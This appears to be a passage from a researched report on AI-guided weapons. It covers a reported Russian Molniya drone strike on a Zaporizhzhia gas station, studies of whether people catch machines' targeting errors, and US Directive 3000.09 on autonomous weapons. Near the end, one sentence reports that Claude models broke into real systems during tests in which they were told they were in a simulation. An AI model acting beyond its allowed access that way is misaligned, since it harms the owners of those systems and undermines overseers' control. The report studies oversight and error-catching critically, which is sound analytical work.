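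2. **Detection.** Near the destination, a program called an object detector examines the video frame by frame. Developers have trained it on thousands of labelled images. For each object it recognises, a typical detector gives a position in the picture, a class such as "military truck" or "fuel tank", and a confidence score.
3. **Choice.** The software discards detections with low scores and applies a rule to the rest, such as taking the highest score or the most valuable class. Nobody has published the Molniya's rule.
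4. **Final approach.** The software follows the chosen object from frame to frame and steers towards it until impact.

The detector reports only the classes of object it has learned. If "person" is not one of them, or if the software has no rule for breaking off when it detects one, a crowd beside the fuel tank will not stop the attack. Lowering the minimum score makes the drone miss fewer real targets but, as with Lavender's scores, flag more things that only resemble them.

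Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, believed the developers had trained the Molniya's software in a virtual environment. If so, its behaviour over a real street would depend on how closely the simulation matched that street, including the buildings around the target.

Most military drones with AI guidance do much less than this. The Lupynis, which dozens of Ukrainian units use, has software that takes control for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Usually, a pilot picks the target before this kind of software takes over. The American-made Hornet reportedly does more. Its software may flag objects, an operator selects one, and the drone attacks it without further help, as RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* explains.

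| | Last-mile guidance | Hornet, as reported | Molniya, by the Ukrainian account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the area | Person | Person | Person |
| Finds possible targets | Person | Person or software | Software |
| Chooses the object to hit | Person | Person | Software |
| Flies the final approach | Software | Software | Software |

### The place, the aim point and the wall

People deliberately chose the gas station. Ivan Fedorov, the head of the regional administration, said that day that Russian forces had been attacking the city's gas stations since the morning, according to IRTAFAX's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*. A few days later, a drone killed another person at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, UNN's *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье* reported. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis, told NPR that with any tool "it's the human that decides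 how to use that tool". He was defending his industry, but his remark fits this part of the attack.

The software apparently chose the aim point. Its developers had trained it to find propane tanks, and the drone flew towards a place that had them. Calling this a mistaken engagement would be misleading, because nothing published suggests that the software misidentified what it aimed at.

The only clear malfunction is that the drone failed to get around a building near the gas station on its approach. Faulty steering software may have caused this, but a gust of wind or a damaged wing could have too, and investigators have not published a cause. A drone with last-mile guidance could have hit the same building, because software also flies the final stretch of its attack.

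It isn't clear that the malfunction increased the death toll. The three victims might have survived if the drone had reached the tanks, but an exploding propane tank at a working gas station could have killed many more people. A table of hits and misses would count this attack as a miss, and better steering would have made it a hit without necessarily protecting anyone.

The attack fits unlawful firing best of the four kinds of firing incident. A gas station that supplies an army can be a lawful target, but the attacker has to weigh the military gain against the expected harm to civilians. Ukrainian authorities opened a war-crimes case the same day. If the attack was a crime, it began with the decision to send explosives to a place where people were filling their cars, and a drone with perfect target detection would still have carried it out.

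Autonomy did make the attack harder to stop, because the drone had no radio link to jam and sent no signals for a detector to pick up. "A drone detector no longer saves you," Beskrestnov warned of the earlier Molniya. Autonomy also removed the last person who might have seen customers at the pumps and turned the drone away. That may have made little difference here. If Leonkov is right that people were directing other attacks on gas stations in real time, a pilot might well have gone ahead.

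### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine has tried similar weapons. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters went to the front in 2024 in a "Terminator mode", with no video feed or connection to a pilot. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, quoted in Niles's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", Tom's Hardware reports. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a contested town in the east, and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it.

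Kokhanovskyy sells drones, so he has a reason to advertise what they can do. His figures also leave seven of the ten drones unexplained, even if each soldier and the truck was hit by a separate one. The seven may have hit the same targets again, crashed in a field or struck something that the later flights did not find. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may leave no video and no operator's log, which makes violations easy to deny. The Molniyas were an exception only because some failed to explode and their computers were readable.

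Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has acknowledged newer tests. According to *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, a report by the Ukrainian site Censor.net, he said in an interview that a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea and that no civilians had died. He did not say how many drones flew or how anyone checked what they hit. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes. That is hard to reconcile with Fedorov's account, though the spokesman may have meant regular operations and not tests.

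Fuel was a target in both Crimea and Zaporizhzhia, so the two countries may have trained their detectors on similar objects. The risk to civilians depends heavily on whether the fuel tanks are in a guarded depot or beside a shop.

### Zebra stripes and school buses

Russian crews have begun painting military trucks with bold stripes to confuse Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes a truck "out of distribution", meaning it no longer looks like the images the detector learned from. A person can still easily recognise the truck. The developers need thousands of new images to retrain the software, and the Russians can change the pattern before the retraining is done. Brave1 said only that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting.

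When a drone fails to recognise a striped truck, the danger is that it could keep searching and find something else, or that its developers could respond by making the detector less strict. A detector that accepts trucks in any pattern will probably accept more civilian trucks, and Ukraine's drones look for targets on roads that soldiers and civilians share. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, gave RFE/RL the example of a detector trained on military buses, which must not mistake school buses for them.

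Long flights add another source of error. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could develop a fault on the way and threaten civilians or its own side. The expert did not expect operators to disappear even in the medium term. The reported attack on Zaporizhzhia involved a much shorter flight, and a person had chosen the destination.

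### Damage before people regain control

Paul Scharre measures a weapon's danger by the harm it can do before people regain control. Nobody can regain control of a Molniya after launch, but it can explode only once. By this measure, a single Molniya is less dangerous than a reusable drone with several missiles.

The measure looks worse for the whole fleet. Russia launched Molniyas in successive waves. If their software had a serious fault, people would regain control only when they learned of it and stopped launching. Without video from the drones, they would have to learn of it from reconnaissance flights or news reports, and several more waves might leave before then.

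Identical software also makes drones more likely to err together. Suppose ten drones attack together and each has a 5% chance of choosing a wrong object. If their errors are independent, about 40% of such raids will include at least one error, but all ten drones will almost never be wrong at once. If one shared flaw causes every error, only 5% of raids will go wrong, but in those raids all ten drones will hit wrong objects. The average is half an error per raid in both cases. Real drones would fall in between, because they share software but approach from different angles, so their cameras record slightly different scenes.

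Shared software also makes flaws faster to correct. Once engineers understand a flaw, they can fix it in every drone that hasn't been launched, which is much faster than retraining thousands of pilots. But they have to discover the flaw first. Arthur Holland Michel of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament institute, called failures of this sort "known unknowns", meaning that engineers can expect them but can't predict which conditions will cause them or what the software will do.

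Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, explain why safety rules for such systems are hard to write. Suppose a detector wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat. A guard who has to act on the alert can see on the video that the man has no weapon, but if the detector controls an autonomous weapon, the error leads directly to an attack. Commanders may be unable to write a restriction that prevents this, because they don't know what causes the detector to fail.

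### Limits on area, time and target type

Supporters of restricted autonomy can reply that a commander can limit the consequences of failures without predicting each one. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states restrict where autonomous weapons operate, for how long and against what. These limits work without a radio link, mainly by giving a weapon fewer chances to pick a wrong target. If a detector mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one, a drone that searches a district with 1,000 civilian vehicles will find one false target on average. With the same detector, the average in a fenced depot with ten civilian vehicles is 0.01.

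An area limit would have saved the three people in Zaporizhzhia only if it had excluded the city. According to the Ukrainian account, the drone already had a small area, the gas station, but the people who chose that area had included the civilians in it. A boundary around the pumps would not have stopped the drone from hitting the building next door, so the permitted area would need a margin for crashes. The limit would also depend on navigation, because a drone that misjudged its position by 300 metres would misplace the boundary by the same distance.

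A time limit would probably have changed little. Time limits help with weapons that circle for hours while the situation below changes, and there is no report that this drone searched for long. Customers at a gas station also come and go within minutes. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes nine minutes to cover 15 kilometres, so even an accurate count of the people at the pumps would have been out of date by the time the drone arrived.

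Limiting the types of target the drone could attack would have had the best chance of preventing the deaths. The Red Cross proposed allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Software restricted to those targets should have found nothing to attack at an ordinary gas station, though its developers would also have had to program the drone to come down somewhere harmless when it found no target. In the reported Terminator mode, a drone kills everything it sees, so the safety of civilians depends entirely on the commander sending it to a place where there are none.

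Even this limit relies on the detector, which could mistake a delivery van for an armoured vehicle. Wood and Rebera worry about unforeseen errors like this and want commanders with good judgment to decide when such a weapon is fit to use. A commander who distrusted the detector could send the drone only against armoured vehicles and only to a stretch of front that civilians had left, so that a mistaken strike would probably hit an empty field or another military object.

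If the Ukrainian reading of the code is right, however, Russian developers deliberately put propane tanks on the target list of the software used in Zaporizhzhia, and commanders then sent the drones to places that had them. Limits of this kind can contain a machine's errors when the people who set them want to spare civilians. Against an attacker who has decided to burn gas stations, they would work only if someone else could inspect the software and enforce them.

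## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Once the Russian drone was flying towards Zaporizhzhia, nobody could correct its software's choice of target. A person in the loop can correct such a choice, but only after noticing that the machine is wrong. Researchers have tested how often students, cadets, doctors and members of the public notice such mistakes, with widely varying results. Experiments with serving soldiers and officers have mostly measured their trust in AI, which is easier to measure than whether they catch its errors.

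### The review formula

Suppose that software proposes targets, a reviewer approves or rejects each one, and a crew fires at every approved target. Let e be the share of proposals that are wrong and d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. Then, as a share of all proposals,

wrong firings = e × (1 − d)

If the machine is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer catches 90% of its errors, 1% of proposals end in a wrong firing. If the reviewer catches only 20%, the figure is 8%.

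Suppose also that people working alone choose the wrong target 5% of the time. The same machine then reduces errors only if d exceeds 50%, because 10% × (1 − 0.5) is 5%. For any human error rate h, the break-even point is d = 1 − h/e. If a machine is wrong 6% of the time, the reviewer must catch more than about 17% of its errors. A machine that is wrong less than 5% of the time would make fewer errors than these people even if the reviewer approved everything.

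The formula leaves out correct targets that the reviewer rejects. The first machine gets 90 of its 100 proposals right. A reviewer who catches nine of the ten errors but also rejects half of the correct targets allows 45 correct firings and one wrong one. There are no more wrong firings than before, but half of the correct targets are missed, and if those are incoming missiles, people may die.

It also treats d as a single number, although reviewers will catch almost none of the errors that come from data they share with the machine, such as the old record of the school at Minab. If half of the machine's errors come from shared data and reviewers catch 90% of the rest, d is about 45%, which is below the break-even point in the example. People working alone from the same records would make some of those errors too, so the human baseline has to come from people with equally bad data.

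A reviewer also cannot correct what the software never displays. According to War on the Rocks (2026), AI can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there is a choice to make.

### Redirecting a missile

Mary Cummings, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied automation bias in missile control soon after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US Navy was developing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, and expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether software should recommend which missile to send to a new target.

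Sixty-four engineering students trained for about an hour and a half, then received a printed table of missiles, targets and deadlines. Each student chose a missile twice, once from the table alone and once with symbols showing how a computer had ranked the missiles. Half of the students also had intelligence that the computer had not used and that made its top-ranked missile the wrong choice.

The recommendations made the students faster but no more accurate overall. They made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right, even though they had the information needed to overrule it. Cummings and Guerlain therefore removed the recommendation from their next prototype. The software would still work out which missiles could reach the target, but the operator would choose among them without a suggestion.

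This was a small test on paper, with two decisions per student, and Cummings and Guerlain acknowledged that it did not establish cause and effect. The students were also given the target, so the test covered choosing a weapon, not telling a fighter from a civilian. But Cummings and Guerlain cite a similar result from pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Accurate computer advice improved the pilots' decisions, while pilots given wrong advice did worse than those with no computer.

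### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play a drone operator. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, some with a symbol for enemies and some with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, which they could then change before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's introduction included a warning that it could make mistakes, but participants were not told that its answers were random.

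| | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 American adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision on whether to kill | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identified correctly before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identified correctly after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online experiment, a humanlike appearance made little difference. Participants gave way to a talking humanoid in 68% of disagreements and to a plain machine that answered in text in 65%. When the robot randomly agreed with someone's first answer, that person almost never changed it and became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale. A reviewer who has made a mistake may therefore become surer of it when the machine makes the same one.

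The percentages do not give a value for d. Some of the people who changed their answers were correcting a mistake, because the robot objected to wrong answers as well as right ones. The participants also could not check their answers once the symbol had disappeared. Those in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They were wrong to believe that it had a better memory, but deferring to it was reasonable given that belief. Holbrook and colleagues accept that their task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures".

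In one encouraging result, participants were less likely to abandon an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy", which suggests that they were more reluctant to follow the robot when that meant killing someone than when it meant sparing them.

### Nine countries and West Point

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) taught about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most rounds, they received a recommendation, which the survey attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

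Horowitz and Kahn also measured how much each person knew about AI, had heard about it and had used it. People with the least background changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a moderate background know enough to trust AI but not enough to recognise its limits. If so, a short introductory course could make soldiers more likely to follow bad advice.

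The curve measures reliance, though, which includes people who used the advice well by changing a wrong answer to a right one. Its upper end is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main analysis covered the easier rounds, in which the visible parts of the aircraft were enough to identify it. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the civilians 18%, and the margins of error do not overlap.

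Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including courses on AI, may explain the difference, but they did not test this. The cadets were volunteers, took the survey three years after the civilians and were much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than chance. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. But background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice, which weakens the case for AI courses as the explanation.

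The cadets probably caught fewer than 92% of the machine's errors. Kahn and colleagues describe their analysis as covering advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there would be about 519 rounds with AI advice of any kind, and the analysis covers 516. A cadet who had already made the mistake that the AI then recommended, and who stuck to it, would count as having resisted bad advice.

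If cadets were wrong 23% of the time before any advice, as in the practice rounds, and wrong advice misled them in another 8% of rounds, they ended up wrong in about 31% of the rounds with wrong advice. This rough correction makes d about 69%. The same calculation gives about 34% for the civilians. Both estimates are uncertain because the practice rounds had no time limit and showed the whole aircraft.

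The same doubt affects the study's most surprising result, that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of all the rounds analysed. If the analysis includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant's correct answer, many of these apparent rejections were people keeping an answer that the AI had confirmed.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as "still undergoing testing". Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response to the testing description as well-judged trust, which it would be if the description were true. But both advisers in the experiment were equally likely to be wrong, so describing one as extensively tested also made its bad advice more persuasive.

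### Soldiers who trusted the machine less

The largest of these military studies, *Black Box Warfare* (2026, Journal of Conflict Resolution), found that soldiers trusted AI less than they trusted people. It used a close replica of an AI targeting system. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

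Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, summarises a study conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study found no automation bias. Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have assumed such bias too readily and have overlooked algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable.

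This is good evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically defer to AI, but approval rates do not measure how many wrong targets people caught. If, for example, participants approved 80% of the strikes proposed by officers and 70% of those proposed by software, they could still have missed most of the errors in both groups. Detailed information seems to have made participants more willing to approve the software's proposals, which is an improvement only if those proposals are right.

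The Israeli result also contrasts with the 20-second checks officers described in Gaza. Both could be accurate, because a survey respondent has no commander demanding more targets, and the officers in Gaza were using software the army had already authorised.

Other studies have found reluctance to use AI advice. The Australian Army Research Centre put participants in realistic simulations of lethal-force decisions and concluded that people may disregard an AI system's data. This pilot study had not ruled out other explanations, so the centre later ran a follow-up with tighter controls. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students judged recommendations taken from real Dutch government reports on cyber threats. They tended to disagree with advice labelled as coming from AI. The advice was presumably sound, and the review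 formula leaves out the error of rejecting sound advice.

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. He asked what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions, so his results do not show whether they would notice its mistakes.

These results might be different when people know their adviser well. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked with either a robot or a human assistant for three months. They then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. Their assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. About half of the cadets changed their answers towards this option, 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a person. The assistant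 then advised them to protect civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again.

This experiment cannot measure d either, because the dilemma had no correct answer. It suggests that people may follow advice from a familiar machine about as readily as advice from a familiar person. It also suggests that presenting the opposing case can undo the effect of a recommendation, although some cadets may just have followed whatever advice came last.

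### Radiologists and language models

Medical research has measured d more directly, using experts doing a version of their own job. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

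The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. If a correct rating counts as catching the error, d was about 20%, 25% and 46% for the three groups, so even the best group would fall short of the 50% needed in the earlier example. The experimenters made up the suggestions, which were wrong more often than those of a product a hospital would buy. The study therefore measures how doctors respond to advice they attribute to AI.

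There is less evidence about language models, which now write intelligence reports as well as medical summaries. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which a language model's wrong advice misled physicians making diagnoses. The trial shows that automation bias occurs with language models, but not that it is worse than with older software. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make a model's answers more credible, which is plausible and would help explain how a false report about a Chinese ship got as far as it did. But *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified directly tested whether fluent language increases automation bias.

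None of the military experiments above tested whether officers can catch a false statement in a language model's report. Catching one may be harder than identifying an aircraft, because an invented fact can be consistent with the rest of the report.

### What raises or lowers the catch rate

Armed forces often propose more time, better training or clearer explanations to make human review work. The experiments support some of these remedies more strongly than others.

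| Condition | Finding | How far it has been tested |
|---|---|---|
| Less time | In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers more often in harder rounds | The harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unknown |
| Heavier workload | People under mental strain skip checks more often, according to a review of aviation, medical and military studies cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* | Well tested, but rarely on choosing targets |
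| Training | Cadets followed less bad advice than civilians, and very experienced radiologists followed less than beginners | Experience seems to help, but the value of any particular course is an assumption |
| Explanations | Detailed information removed Israeli soldiers' preference for human sources | Tested for approval of strikes, not for catching errors |
| Independent information | Students with contrary intelligence still made more mistakes after a wrong recommendation | Tested in one small study, which did not compare different amounts of information |
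| Knowledge of the error rate | A warning about AI errors reduced their influence in a simulated medical task | Tested outside the armed forces |

The last finding comes from *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, which used invented diseases and tissue samples. The warning probably has to be specific to work. Holbrook's robot came with a general warning that it could be wrong, and most people still deferred to it. An officer who knows that a detector often mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles has a reason to look at the image again when it reports an armoured vehicle.

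More time helps only if the reviewer can use it to check something. Holbrook's participants could study the final photograph as long as they liked, but it no longer contained the information they needed to answer. A reviewer in a targeting cell who sees only a name and a score is in a similar position.

People may also catch more errors when they commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, as they did in the aircraft and drone experiments. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of thought before the AI's recommendation appears, and cite a study in which such measures reduced overreliance in a healthy-meal planning task. It is still an assumption that this would work for choosing targets. Reviewers of a list like Lavender's saw the machine's answer first, so they may have caught fewer errors than people in these experiments would have.

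Reviewers can also become worse at catching a machine's errors when the machine improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. As an invented example, suppose that engineers cut the machine's error rate from 10% to 2%, but reviewers relax and catch only 40% of its errors instead of 90%. Wrong firings would rise from 1% of proposals to 1.2%. A government therefore cannot measure d with an old version of the software and assume that it will stay the same after an upgrade.

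### From the laboratory to combat

Some features of these experiments probably make people look worse at catching a machine's mistakes than trained soldiers would be. Most participants were amateurs, they worked alone, and nobody's life depended on their answers. A real targeting cell has specialists who can question one another and may have other sources to consult. The difference between cadets and civilians also suggests that results from the general public exaggerate the danger for armed forces.

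Other features of the experiments make review look easier than it is. The West Point survey took about 12 minutes, while a soldier may watch a screen for months. In the aircraft studies, the AI's advice was wrong about half the time. An officer who reviews 20 proposals a day from software with a 1% error rate would see one error every five days on average, and people are likely to be less alert for something that rare. Commanders can also pressure reviewers to approve targets, or train them to trust the system, as the Army trained its Patriot crews. Kahn and colleagues point out that such procedures can cause errors even if the operator has no automation bias.

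Laboratory results therefore apply only partly to military use. They show that reviewers can miss errors, and that the share they catch depends on who they are and what they can check. The value of d for a particular weapon or headquarters cannot be taken from these experiments.

An armed force could measure that value by planting known errors among the proposals in its exercises, without telling reviewers which proposals were wrong. It would have to make the errors about as rare as real ones, include some that come from outdated records, and count the correct targets that reviewers rejected. It would also need many trials. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could be from about 50% to 69%. That result would barely settle whether they had passed the break-even point in the example.

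## The US rule on autonomous weapons and what testing can prove

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires realistic tests and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before troops can use them. It does not require the armed forces to measure how many of a machine's errors their crews catch. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest published text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), neither bans autonomous weapons nor sets a maximum error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how safe an approved weapon is without knowing how many trials it passed and how closely these resembled combat.

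### Human judgment and acceptable risk

The directive requires weapons to let their commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It permits weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, so a person does not have to approve every shot. A commander might exercise enough judgment by deciding where, when and against what to send a drone, even if nobody chose the object it hit.

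The Arms Control Association criticised the Pentagon for not explaining "appropriate" in either version of the rule. Some vagueness may be hard to avoid, because a ship facing a dozen missiles and a drone hunting trucks on a road need different kinds of control. But two officials could disagree about whether a weapon meets the rule.

The rule also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. The Patriot batteries of 2003 would probably have failed that standard, if Hawley is right that an officer ordered launchers to "ready" without realising that they would fire.

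The directive is meant to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Its definition of failure covers operators' mistakes, poor interaction between crew and machine, and enemy jamming, as well as faulty code. This is sensible, because a crew's misunderstanding can kill as many people as a software bug.

The directive's glossary, though, defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that it does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. This is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires protects nobody, but the directive does not define an acceptable level. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Such thresholds may exist in secret documents.

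### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Three senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. In the first, the officials check the design, the plans for testing and a preliminary legal opinion. In the second, they check that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that its operators have adequate training, and that somebody will monitor it in use.

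Some weapons can skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

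The two exemptions for defensive weapons cover only those that target equipment, not people. All four kinds of weapon still have to go through the directive's testing.

A drone that chose its own target without supervision, as the Molniya reportedly did in Zaporizhzhia, would need senior review. A drone with last-mile guidance would not, because its pilot selects the target. Patriot appears to qualify for the exemption for defending bases. A base under missile attack needs a fast defence, which is a good argument for the exemption. Armed forces' decades of experience with such weapons are a weaker argument for less scrutiny, because that experience includes Patriot's friendly fire in 2003.

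The directive also doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, so it probably doesn't cover stand-alone targeting software such as Maven. Yet a wrong entry in a target database can kill far more people than a fault in one missile.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the separate testing section, so developers would still have to test the weapon, but senior officials would no longer have to confirm that the tests were good enough. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers, summarised in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

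### The directive in late 2026

The directive is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until about 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year after that. No update was public by early December, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force.

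The Pentagon may have revised its rule on autonomous weapons without announcing it. In April it revised its doctrine on choosing targets without an announcement, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new doctrine describes current systems as having a human in the loop and envisages later ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that American forces may eventually have to adopt completely autonomous systems.

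When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human was "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI did not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice; the directive does not require a person in the loop.

Trump's memorandum could lead to a stricter directive or a looser one. It blames earlier administrations for slowing AI adoption and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers. But it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and its definition of robustness includes performing well in conditions a system was not built for. It gave officials 120 days to propose standard testing methods. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that people in Washington are debating whether the existing safeguards are adequate. Tan (2026) argues in *The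 Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

Other decisions have already changed how the directive is likely to work in practice. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda setting out what Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) calls a wartime-speed agenda for AI. One of them, the AI strategy, did not repeal the directive, but it listed testing and certification among the obstacles to rapid fielding. It also created a board that can waive internal requirements not set by statute, including the directive. Nothing made public so far indicates that the board has waived any part of it.

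The Pentagon's independent test office has also shrunk. Under the directive, its director sets standards for realistic testing, approves test plans for major weapons and decides what data the services must collect after fielding. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 46, about half the previous number, saying it duplicated other work. The cut leaves fewer people outside the services to judge whether trials are realistic, though it won't necessarily reduce the number of trials, because the services run most of them.

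In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The division that helps staff apply those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

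Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few for a reliable estimate, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The survey still suggests that a written requirement for monitoring may not lead to any monitoring.

Hegseth also wants a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The office planning it will develop a weapons-buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. Its testers would understand the weapons well but would work for the organisation that wanted to use them.

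### Anthropic's objection

Early in 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its restrictions on using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that even the most advanced models were not reliable enough to run these weapons, but he did not rule out using AI in them later.

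The Pentagon answered that it did not want to use AI in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a supplier should not decide how the military used lawful technology. Its January policy required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Trump's memorandum later ordered agencies to prevent companies from disabling or secretly altering AI systems that troops depend on.

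The Pentagon has a reasonable concern, because a supplier that could switch off military software during a war would be dangerous in itself. But the Pentagon's answer was about who should decide, and it published no evidence that the models were reliable enough. Anthropic did not publish an error rate for choosing targets either. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests in which they were told they were in a simulation.

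Amodei's argument also does not necessarily apply to every autonomous weapon. The small object detector in a drone is very different from a large language model, and either might be better at a given task. To settle the question, testers would have to choose a task and a maximum error rate, then run enough trials to show that the system stayed below that rate.

### How many trials it takes

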